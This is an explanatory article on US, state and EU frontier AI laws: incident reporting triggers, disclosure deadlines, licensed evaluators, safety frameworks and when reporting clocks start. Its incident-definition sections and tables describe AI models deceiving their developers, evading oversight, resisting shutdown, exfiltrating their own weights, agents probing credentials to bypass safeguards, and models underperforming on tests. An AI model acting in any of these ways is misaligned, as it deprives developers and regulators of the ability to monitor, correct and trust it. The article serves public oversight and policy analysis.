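# Disclosure deadlines and government-recognised evaluators in frontier AI law

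## What the two instruments are and where they stand in law

Disclosure deadlines and government-recognised evaluators are two legal instruments that give governments information about what happens inside the companies building the most capable AI models. A disclosure deadline requires a company to report a dangerous test result or an incident to a public authority within a fixed time. A recognised evaluator is an outside organisation that a government has licensed, accredited, designated or registered to examine these companies. Both instruments concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more computing power than a legal threshold, and both place duties on the developer, the company that trains the model.

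Legislators call the harm they are concerned with catastrophic risk. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives a typical definition. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety statutes and the European Union has its AI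 Act, but Congress has passed nothing comparable.

### What developers know and governments do not

Nobody can tell from a model's design what it will be able to do. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical parameters, called the model weights, and no engineer writes in the ability to find a software flaw or plan a synthesis. Someone has to test the model to learn whether it has such an ability. At first only the developer can do this, because it holds the weights, the unreleased versions and the logs of how its own staff use them. Outsiders may never get to test a model that a company keeps for internal use.

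Trahan, for example, acted on information a company had chosen to publish. According to the legal think tank LawAI, she wrote that the announcement of the cyber capabilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, moved her to support federal legislation. The government has some access of its own through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. CAISI works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That work is voluntary, so a company can decline it.

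The gap may be widening. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told the Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful because it is harder to understand why they act as they do. Her institute campaigns for mandatory audits, so she has an interest in making this argument. Still, *Trump's AI Accord*, a National Law Review commentary written from a business-law perspective, starts from a similar premise, that developers have technical knowledge that regulators and outsiders may lack.

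A dangerous-capability test is the usual way to produce that knowledge. It starts from a threat, such as a model helping an unskilled intruder break into a power company's network. Testers split the threat into the steps a human attacker would have to complete and build tasks to represent them, such as finding a flaw in a program, moving from one machine to another, or copying a file. They run the model on these tasks in an isolated computer environment, with the tools an attacker would supply, and often use a version that does not refuse requests, since a refusal hides what the model could do. Because the output varies from run to run, they repeat each task and record how often the model succeeds. They then compare the score with a reference point, such as the performance of human experts, the performance of novices with a search engine, or a threshold that the developer wrote down beforehand.

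A success shows that the model has the ability being tested, but a failure may only mean that the testers allowed too little time or wrote a poor prompt, or that the model performed below its ability. Two competent teams can therefore test the same model and reach different estimates of its maximum ability, and a developer that wants a low score can get one by putting little effort into the test.

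How far anyone can standardise this is in dispute. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a blueprint for a federal framework and objects that the blueprint's severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. Taken literally, that seems too strong, since developers already run their own evaluations and publish safety assessments, as Kumari notes in *US AI accord*. The objection is harder to dismiss as a point about law, because a statute needs a method that two evaluators would apply in the same way, and a company's in-house practice does not supply one.

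A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out in advance how it will act on the results of its model tests. The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines it as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The core of a framework is a conditional rule. The developer names thresholds of dangerous capability, tests each model against them, and uses the results to decide whether to release the model or use it internally. For example, a company might hold back a model that can complete a network intrusion unaided until the model's safeguards have withstood a set period of attack by testers. The bill would also require the framework to cover the security of the weights, incident response, the use of outside assessors, and the internal governance that makes staff follow it. Developers write their own frameworks and set their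 own thresholds, but the bill would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements by regulation.

### How a deadline and an evaluator fit together

A disclosure deadline requires a developer to tell the government what it already knows sooner than it might choose to. It does not uncover facts that nobody has looked for, and it may even discourage developers from looking. If a developer must report a bad test result but has nothing to report when it hasn't tested, the easiest way to comply with the law is to test less or to write up the results vaguely.

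An evaluator with access to the records can address that weakness by checking whether the developer ran the tests that the framework called for and filed reports that match the logs. But many evaluators report at intervals. If someone steals a model's weights in March, an audit due in November is little use, so a reporting duty has to cover the months between.

The July bill also links the two instruments by setting a deadline for evaluators themselves when they conclude that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

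A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework, while an adequacy assessment checks whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. A company that sets its danger thresholds so high that no model ever reaches them can pass a compliance audit every year. An adequacy assessment would catch this, provided the evaluator has a standard to judge by. The standard in the July text is that a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. An evaluator would therefore have to weigh, for example, faster drug research against a small and poorly known chance of mass death.

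### Which companies the laws cover

US legislators have mostly settled on a threshold of 10^26 operations, the individual arithmetic steps that computers perform during training. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach it. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by training in stages. The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25, a tenth of the US figure, at which it presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", its term for the danger that brings the heaviest duties.

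Computing power is a rough proxy for danger. It is useful because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, but learns what the model can do only afterwards. However, methods improve, so developers need less computation each year to reach the same ability, and a threshold that tracked danger would have to fall over time. The July bill requires the Under Secretary to consider algorithmic efficiency when reviewing the threshold, but allows the Under Secretary only to raise it. Congress would have to amend the statute to cover a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

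The July bill sorts developers above the computing threshold into three tiers by money. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, each tier carries all the duties of the tiers below it. In the table below, "critical safety incident" is the statutory term for events such as theft of model weights or loss of control.

| Tier in the July 2026 FRONTIER Act | Test | Duties that begin at this tier |
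|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Gross revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly compliance audit; register with the Under Secretary; report catastrophic risk from its models, including from internal use |
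| Very large frontier developer | Gross revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion over the past 36 months | Retain a licensed evaluator for ongoing adequacy assessment |

Under the bill, the government would license only one kind of evaluator, the independent verification organisations (IVOs) that evaluate top-tier developers. A large developer below that tier would choose its own compliance auditor, which must have demonstrated competence and no financial interest in the developer.

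The amounts cover three years, so the $50 million revenue threshold works out to under $17 million a year, and for most companies the spending test decides whether they count as large. California's SB 53 puts its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue in a single year. The sponsors wanted coverage to follow investment. A statement that Rep. Jay Obernolte's office published with the bill argues that this avoids "one-size-fits-all mandates" and spares smaller innovators. But a developer must meet both tests to move up a tier, so an investor-funded laboratory with no revenue could spend $10 billion on training and still have only the bottom tier's duties.

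An earlier draft exempted more companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the June 2026 version, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, counted a company as a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in revenue. The July bill dropped that condition, so a laboratory without revenue would at least have to report incidents.

### Executive orders and the White House accord

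The United States has had a mandatory reporting rule for frontier models once before, under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry and demand information from companies for national defence. It required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, how they protected the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harm. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations. The department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

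The duty lasted fifteen months. It did not provide for an outside evaluator, so the government was to receive the companies' own results and take them largely on trust. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes what followed as a sharp departure, with policy turning towards winning a race against China and removing burdensome rules.

In early June 2026 the administration again sought access to new frontier models, this time through voluntary federal reviews. Trump signed an order setting up the reviews, as Roll Call noted in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Participating developers give agencies early access to a model, and cyber risk is a main concern. The reviews may have become less voluntary in practice than they are under the order. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest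 AI bills yet*, a survey for the AI policy newsletter Transformer, write that a bill requiring government approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It describes four layers of control: a company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a board committee oversees the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". As the National Law Review commentary notes, it has no legal force, sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it.

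Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. According to the White House's account, reported by CNA (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and "will aim" to have the board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. The auditors will be external but will have no official recognition. Each company picks its own, and as Kumari points out, the accord specifies no single testing method. The auditors' reports go to the company's board, and the accord does not require anyone to disclose their contents to the government. By early 2027 several developers should have an auditor in place. Congress could build on this arrangement in legislation, or the companies could cite it as a reason not to legislate.

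### Status in December 2026

| Measure | Status | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| California SB 813 | State bill from 2025 | Private IVOs with state recognition |
| New York RAISE Act | Law since December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports to the state |
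| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Frontier safety duties closely related to those of California and New York |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties on general-purpose models since August 2025 | Model evaluations and serious-incident reports; the Code is a voluntary way to show compliance |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | In House committee since 23 July 2026; Trahan has outlined a revision | Incident reports, compliance audits, licensed IVOs |
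| AI Incident Reporting Act | Federal bill, not law | Mandatory incident reports |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill of 3 December 2026 | Government approval before release; IVOs |
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft | Federal safety standards; government evaluators inside companies; incident reports |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Discussion draft, public since a leak in October 2026 | A developer's own proposal for federal rules |

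Hashim and colleagues count three serious frontier bills in Congress: the SAFE draft, the MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The proposals differ on who would examine models and what the results would affect. Under MONITOR, which Senator Adam Schiff of California announced in a release carried by Targeted News Service, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and IVOs would examine the models. FRONTIER also relies on IVOs but sets no binding federal safety standards. SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models against government standards before both internal and external deployment. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat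 and one of its sponsors, said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that this is needed because companies now write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. SAFE is the strictest of the three and the only one with a Republican backer. It would also be slow to take effect, with most of its measures starting 18 months after enactment, compared with a year for the first frameworks and compliance audits under the July FRONTIER text.

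FRONTIER now exists in two versions, and the definitions and tier amounts above come from the July one. That version would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and its sponsors had the California, New York and Illinois statutes in mind. Trahan released a summary of a new version on 19 November. It would keep state laws that protect more and displace only weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), which found no bill text a week later. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not put his name to the new version.

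Anthropic's draft drew attention because the company has long presented itself as more cautious than its competitors. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop legally than it is today. Six weeks later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that went much further. It included independent evaluators with "employee-like access" inside companies and government authority to block unsafe models (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

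Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, but the Associated Press found no consensus yet on which ideas would survive into a final law, and Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. Bills that the present Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January will lapse, and sponsors who want to continue will have to reintroduce them. New York's law takes effect on 1 January.

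## Deciding what must be disclosed

A disclosure law needs a trigger, the fact or event that creates the duty to disclose. Frontier AI laws and bills use four triggers. A developer may have to report when its model causes harm, when something dangerous happens but hurts no one, when a test shows that the model can do something dangerous, or when the developer releases a model or reaches a set date.

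Harm is the easiest disclosure trigger to apply because deaths and wrecked systems are visible from outside the company. That visibility also means that reports triggered by harm add the least information. A government will learn of a mass poisoning from hospitals, for example, so the developer's report mainly adds the link to a model. The report also arrives after the catastrophe that the law was supposed to prevent.

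A trigger based on dangerous events covers things that outsiders would rarely notice, such as the theft of model weights, while there is still time to act. But it works only if the developer notices them, and it does not cover a model that could help someone build a weapon but has not yet done so. To cover such a model, a law has to require reporting of the test result or observation that shows the capability. A trigger based on such findings can give the earliest warning, but somebody has to decide how much capability is enough, and evidence often builds up over many test runs with no obvious moment of discovery.

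Reporting deadlines tied to fixed dates or model releases require no such judgement. The regulator knows when these reports are due, so it can tell at once if one is missing, which it cannot do for an incident it has never heard of. But a finding made the day after a filing can go unreported for months until the next filing is due, and a deadline tied to release never applies to a model that the company keeps for internal use.

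### How the definitions of an incident differ

California's SB 53 and the July text of the FRONTIER Act both require reports of a "critical safety incident", which each defines in four clauses. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) has a longer list, which it calls "reportable activity". Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced that bill as H.R. 9477 in June 2026, and it was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan.

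| Event | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights | Unauthorised access, modification or removal that results in death or bodily injury | Any unauthorised access, modification or removal | Unauthorised access or theft, attempted theft with a credible prospect of success, or a model's own attempt to move its weights outside a test environment |
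| Catastrophic harm | Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | Same | No separate clause |
| Loss of control | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Any | Attempts to evade oversight, resist shutdown, gain unauthorised access or otherwise undermine control |
| Deception | Against the developer, to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it, and showing materially increased catastrophic risk | Same | Attempts to deceive evaluators or operators, with a narrower exclusion for tests |
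| Dangerous capability | Not covered | Not covered | Offensive cyber operations, weapons, automated AI research |
| Near miss | Not covered | Not covered | A serious event that something other than the developer's safeguards prevented |

California's clause on weights is nearly useless as a warning because it requires an injury. If a foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights, the developer has no duty to report the theft under this clause until someone is hurt. By then the thieves are running the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot connect it with the injury. The July FRONTIER text removes the injury requirement for both weights and loss of control. California's deception clause never required an injury, and the federal bill repeats that clause almost word for word. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong commentary on the bill, points out that three of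 the four federal triggers therefore require no harm.

Without the injury requirement, the federal clause on weights does not distinguish serious breaches from trivial ones. An engineer who opens a file of weights after her permission has lapsed has gained unauthorised access. "Loss of control" is not among the bill's 22 defined terms, so it could cover an agent that ignores a stop command for a minute as well as a model running on servers that its developer cannot find. The clause on catastrophic harm is ambiguous because it requires "harm resulting from" a catastrophic risk but does not say that the harm itself must reach the scale in the definition of that risk. If an attack that could have killed thousands kills twelve, a cautious lawyer would report it, though a more aggressive one might argue that the clause does not apply.

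New York's legislature filtered events differently. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, covered theft or escape of weights, critical failures of controls, unauthorised use, and a model acting in ways a user had not requested, but only where the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". This test excludes the lapsed permission and includes the theft, but the developer alone judges whether an event meets it. Governor Kathy Hochul then agreed amendments that rewrote much of the act to follow California's law.

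The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The voluntary Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights and cases where a model copies its own weights out of the company.

### Whether behaviour in a test counts

The FRONTIER Act's deception clause depends more than the others on where the behaviour occurs. The model must deceive its own developer, so lying to a customer or an outside evaluator is not enough. The deception must also occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit such behavior". This exclusion covers a test that gives a model a motive and an opportunity to deceive, but not an ordinary programming test in which the model unexpectedly falsifies its logs.

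The exclusion has a good reason behind it. Testers build these scenarios to find out how a model behaves under pressure, and if a developer had to tell the government each time one elicited deception, it could reduce its reports by building gentler scenarios. But a developer is also most likely to first see deception in tests, because it is looking for it there. A chemical company could not withhold a cancer study on the ground that the study was designed to produce tumours.

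Moran's bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, takes a middle position. A developer may leave out behaviour elicited solely by a test designed to elicit it, but only if the model was not in production use and the behaviour is "not indicative of analogous behavior in deployment". The exemption rightly focuses on whether the result predicts behaviour in real use. But this is hard to judge, and a developer that would rather not report can usually find some unrealistic feature in its own test.

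The AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran introduced with the California Democrat Ted Lieu, has a much wider exclusion. It covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", as Broadband Breakfast reported, and that involve systems offered to third parties. The bill would not cover an intrusion into another company's computers that began in a test of an unreleased model, as one did in July 2026.

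### How governments learn of capability findings

Neither SB 53 nor the July FRONTIER Act treats a capability finding as an incident. Both rely on reports at release and on periodic summaries.

Under the July FRONTIER text, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report must describe each assessment of catastrophic risk made under the developer's safety framework, the results, and how far outsiders took part. The developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but must send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. If the release is confidential for security reasons, the developer can delay publication and send the report only to the Under Secretary.

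Because the report may be published together with the model, officials may first learn of a dangerous result on the day customers get access. A laboratory in the lowest tier needs no safety framework, so it may have no framework assessments to describe. A company also doesn't have to publish anything while only it uses the model, because the bill defines deployment as making a model available to third parties and excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation.

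Quarterly summaries cover some of that period. The federal bill requires large developers to send the Under Secretary a summary of an assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use of their frontier models. California requires much the same of its large developers, who report to the Office of Emergency Services. In both cases the developer can choose a different reasonable schedule, but the federal bill requires the Under Secretary's agreement, while California requires only written notice.

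A quarterly summary suits risks that grow gradually, such as a company's increasing reliance on models to write its security code, but it suits sudden discoveries badly. The government may not learn of a result from 2 January until the end of March, and the developer decides how much detail to include. The summary also covers only risks from internal use. If a test shows that members of the public could use an unreleased model to make a pathogen, a developer could reasonably leave it out, because the danger comes mostly from a future release. The bill creates a confidential channel through which large developers can report catastrophic risk from any of their models, but sets no deadline for using it apart from the one for the quarterly summary.

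The AI Incident Reporting Act would close this gap by setting a deadline for reporting the finding itself. A developer would have seven days from when it "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred. Reportable activity includes capabilities that could materially help offensive cyber operations against important software or infrastructure, and capabilities that could help people obtain chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons they otherwise could not. In both cases, the potential danger to national security or public safety must be serious. The bill also covers evidence that a model, "when unprompted", can materially speed up or automate AI research, if the developer believes this could have serious implications.

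The qualification about prompting is odd because, on its natural reading, it excludes the ordinary case, in which a company instructs its model to do research. A model that automates research on instruction would shorten development times just as much as one that starts without being asked.

The bill is also unclear about when the reporting period would start. It requires a report when activity "has occurred", but a capability has no clear date of occurrence. A developer could count from the first successful run, the end of the analysis, or the meeting at which managers accepted the result. The bill's coverage is partly circular too. It sets no computing threshold, and would instead give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" and designate the models and developers that the duty covers. The Secretary would have to give particular weight to whether a model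 has the capabilities on the reportable list, which only the developer may know if the model is new. Commerce could avoid this problem by designating models in advance, based on computing power or developer, which the words "or other" appear to allow.

Elsewhere, developers mostly face no deadline for disclosing their own findings of dangerous capability. SB 53 sets none, and the Kill Switch Act's exclusion for structured testing exempts most findings from its deadlines. The July FRONTIER Act has a seven-day duty that mentions "emergent model capabilities", but it applies to the licensed evaluator of a top-tier developer. The evaluator must file a supplemental report after deciding that new information has invalidated an earlier favourable finding or made earlier recommendations inadequate. A developer that makes the same discovery has no matching duty.

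The EU AI Act comes closer, with a deadline tied to general capability. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model having "high-impact capabilities", or of learning that it will have them. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. In practice, the law's computing threshold usually triggers the deadline, and a result on a weapons test does not. However, the Code of Practice requires its signatories to update their reports to the EU's AI Office when they have grounds to think that their case for a model's safety no longer holds.

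Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act may change the American position, but its text was still unreleased on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Either way, the SAFE and MONITOR proposals would rely less on the developer's report, because the people examining the models could see dangerous results themselves.

### Fifty years of the same duty for chemicals

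Since 1977, section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act has applied to anyone who manufactures, processes or distributes a chemical. A company that obtains information which "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment must immediately inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), unless it knows that the agency already has the information. The duty can apply even if nobody has been hurt, and a study on rats in the company's own laboratory can be enough to trigger it.

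The EPA explained the duty in a 1978 policy statement, which defined a substantial risk as one of considerable concern because of how serious the effect is and how likely it is to happen. Companies could not offset the risk against the product's economic benefits. For the worst effects, such as cancer, birth defects or death, the agency needed hardly any evidence of exposure beyond the chemical's presence on the market. Preliminary results could trigger the duty, so companies could not wait for conclusive proof. The EPA treated a company as having information as soon as an employee who could appreciate its significance obtained it, so executives could not escape the duty by leaving a report unread. The agency took "immediately" to mean within 15 working days, and in 2003 changed this to 30 calendar days. Companies had to report emergencies involving contamination by telephone at once.

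As written, the chemical duty is stronger than anything in the AI bills because it uses a broad standard instead of a list, sets a low threshold for evidence, and has a workable rule for when a large organisation counts as knowing something.

Companies complied with it poorly. In February 1991 the EPA opened a Compliance Audit Program, under which companies searched their files back to 1977 and handed over what they should already have reported. They paid fixed penalties of $15,000 for each late study of effects in humans and $6,000 for each other study, capped at $1 million per company, instead of facing the ordinary maximum of $25,000 for each day of violation. More than 120 companies signed up, and the agency received more than 10,000 late studies and reports.

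That number overstates deliberate concealment. Under the cap, a company paid nothing more after about 167 late animal studies, so it had every reason to submit doubtful cases too. Companies also complained that the EPA had never made clear what counted, and the agency issued a fuller reporting guide only in June 1991, after the programme had begun. Even if most of the studies were borderline, companies had kept thousands of results in their files for up to fourteen years before choosing to treat them as reportable.

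The best-known case under section 8(e) concerns PFOA, a chemical that DuPont used to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. In 1981 DuPont found PFOA in the blood of pregnant workers, and learned that at least one of them had passed it to her fetus. By 1991 it also knew that PFOA had reached a public water supply near the plant, at a level above DuPont's own guideline for community exposure. DuPont reported neither finding to the EPA at the time. The agency got the 1981 data in 2001 from a lawyer who was suing DuPont and had obtained its internal documents.

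The EPA brought a complaint against DuPont in 2004. DuPont argued that the information did not meet the substantial-risk standard, and in December 2005 it settled without admitting liability. It paid a civil penalty of $10.25 million, then the largest administrative penalty in the agency's history, and agreed to spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects.

The DuPont case supports using a capability trigger in AI law, but it also shows how one fails. Scientists did not establish probable links between PFOA and several diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer, in the communities around the plant until 2012. A duty triggered by proven injury would have started about thirty years after DuPont's blood tests. Section 8(e) made the blood tests reportable, and without it the EPA would have had a much weaker case. But the duty gave nobody an early warning, because DuPont decided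 for itself whether its evidence was good enough, and the EPA had no independent way to find out what was in the company's files. DuPont did not report even after exceeding a threshold it had written itself.

The comparison has limits because toxicologists have standard protocols and can repeat a study on the same substance years later. AI testers have no such shared method, so what counts as a finding is less settled. The developer may also replace the model within months, so a duty to report findings "immediately" matters more for AI.

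### A test result near the threshold

Suppose a very large developer tests how well an unreleased model helps people with no laboratory training complete a harmless stand-in for a step in making a biological weapon. With only a search engine, 20 in 100 complete the task. The developer's safety framework sets the danger threshold at 50 in 100 for people with the model's help. The table shows what follows if the score with the model's help is 48, 50 or 60, assuming that nobody has stolen the model's weights and that the model has not deceived anyone.

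| Duty | Score of 48 | Score of 50 | Score of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident (SB 53, July FRONTIER Act) | No report | No report | No report |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, if Commerce has designated the model | Report if the help is material and the potential danger serious | Same test | Same test, easier to meet |
| Transparency report | At release | At release | At release |
| Quarterly summary | Only so far as the risk arises from internal use | Same | Same |
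| Evaluator's seven-day report (July FRONTIER Act) | If the evaluator withdraws an earlier favourable finding | Same | Same, and more likely |
| Safeguards under the developer's own framework | Not required | Depends on the wording | Required |

Even a score of 60, which means people are three times as likely to succeed with the model as without it, does not meet the incident definitions. The developer's threshold determines what the company must do under its own framework, but it has no formal effect on the duty in Moran's bill. A rise from 20 to 48 may well be material help, whatever threshold the company has set. In practice the threshold would still matter, because a developer could cite a score below it as a reason for not believing that the danger was serious.

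If a model scores exactly 50, the answer depends on whether the framework applies to a model that "reaches" the threshold or one that "exceeds" it. The FRONTIER Act refers to outside assessment of the risk that thresholds "will be exceeded", and under that wording a score of 50 would not cross the threshold.

The difference between 48 and 50 per cent is mostly noise. With 100 participants and a true success rate near one half, the standard error is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 100, or 5 percentage points. A model whose true rate is 55 per cent will score below 50 in about 13 per cent of such tests. If the developer runs the test three times, it has about a 35 per cent chance of getting at least one score below the threshold. A company that reports only its lowest score can therefore make a dangerous model appear compliant fairly often without inventing any data. The July bill forbids developers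 from knowingly conveying a false impression in a transparency report, which should cover this practice, but enforcement would depend on someone discovering the other runs.

When developers write their own thresholds, a company with a threshold of 40 has to announce that a model scoring 50 crossed a danger line, while a company with a threshold of 60 can announce that a model with the same score stayed below it. This penalises the more cautious company, and officials who read both reports learn more about the companies' choice of words than about the models. A developer that dislikes a result can also raise its threshold. The July bill requires it to publish a justification within 30 days after a material change to its framework, so the explanation may come after the model's release.

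The Under Secretary could limit this through the minimum requirements for frameworks, which must address how developers identify their thresholds. That power probably doesn't extend to setting a number. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), describes the rulemaking authority as narrow. A simpler fix would be to separate disclosure from the threshold. The developer would report the score, the comparison group and the number of runs for every weapons-related test, and the threshold would govern only its safeguards.

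### Too many reports or too few

Supporters of broad triggers point out that the government currently hears little. Moran's office argued, in a release carried by Capitol Releases, that the United States has had "no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong". In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) described how a laboratory that finds a new dangerous capability could tell the world, notify the government in confidence, or quietly fix the model before release. They proposed a voluntary national hub for such reports. The EPA's experience suggests that voluntary reporting would not be enough, since many chemical companies withheld results they were legally required to report.

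Competition between laboratories is also an argument for requiring disclosure before an incident occurs. If one developer's model suddenly becomes able to find flaws in power-grid software, a rival's model may be able to do so a few months later, and grid operators need the time in between. If only an incident triggers disclosure, they get no notice until someone has used the ability.

Those who prefer narrow triggers worry about cost and about overwhelming the office that reads the reports. American banks, for example, risk heavy penalties for missing a suspicious transaction and almost none for reporting an innocent one, and in the 2023 fiscal year financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports. On cost, PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reports that Moran's office said Commerce would consult developers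 on the thresholds so that the rules do not burden industry unnecessarily. Moran's bill also bars governments, with some exceptions, from using a report to regulate or punish the developer that filed it. This weakens the incentive to test less, though the bill does not require anyone to run a test.

Some disclosure triggers are much more likely than others to produce a flood of reports. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and each runs a limited number of weapons and cyber evaluations on each model, so a small technical staff could read the results even if companies reported every one. Reports of model behaviour could be far more numerous. The AI Incident Reporting Act covers any behaviour "expressing that the model is attempting to" get round safeguards or gain unauthorised access, with no minimum level of seriousness. Agents working on ordinary programming tasks may do this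 in small ways many times a day, for example by trying a password they find in a file. Read literally, the clause could produce thousands of trivial reports, making it hard to spot one about a serious escape attempt.

The bill's clause on near misses has the opposite fault, because it applies only where luck, or someone other than the developer, prevented the harm. If the developer's last working safeguard stops a theft after four others have failed, this clause requires no report, although other laboratories with the same four safeguards would want to know that they had failed.

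A broad trigger for capability findings and a narrower one for behaviour would fit these facts better than any current text. New York's original filter, which required evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, could narrow the triggers for behaviour and for access to weights. For capability findings, the larger danger is under-reporting, because an official can read a needless report in a few hours, while a missing one may leave the developer as the only party that knows what its model can do.

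## Setting the reporting clock

A law that sets a reporting deadline must specify when the clock starts and how long the developer then has to report. A 72-hour limit can easily produce a later report than a 15-day limit if its clock starts late enough, although people usually compare laws by the length of the limit.

### Where the clock starts

A law can start the reporting clock at the event itself, at the first suspicion, when the facts support a reasonable belief that something reportable has happened, or when the company formally determines that it has. Counting from the event is simple, but the deadline may pass before anyone has noticed what happened. Counting from suspicion produces the earliest report a company can realistically make, but also many false alarms. Reasonable belief is an objective test, so a regulator can judge whether the evidence the company held on a given day was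 enough, whatever its managers had concluded. A company controls when it makes a formal determination, so it can delay the start of the clock by postponing that decision.

Suppose thieves copy a model's weights on Monday 1 February 2027. On 8 February a monitoring tool flags unusual outgoing traffic. On Friday 12 February an engineer finds logs showing that the weight files left the network. Outside investigators finish their work on 26 February, and that day a committee of executives formally concludes that a theft took place. The table gives the date a report would be due, assuming the law treats the theft as reportable.

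| Clock starts with | 72 hours | 7 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The theft, 1 February | 4 February | 8 February | 16 February |
| First suspicion, 8 February | 11 February | 15 February | 23 February |
| Reasonable belief, 12 February | 15 February | 19 February | 27 February |
| Formal determination, 26 February | 1 March | 5 March | 13 March |

A 72-hour limit counted from the determination expires on 1 March, two days after a 15-day limit counted from reasonable belief. The two limits differ by 12 days, so a company that takes more than 12 days to move from reasonable belief to a determination will report later under the 72-hour limit, even though that limit looks stricter. Investigations of serious intrusions often take longer than 12 days.

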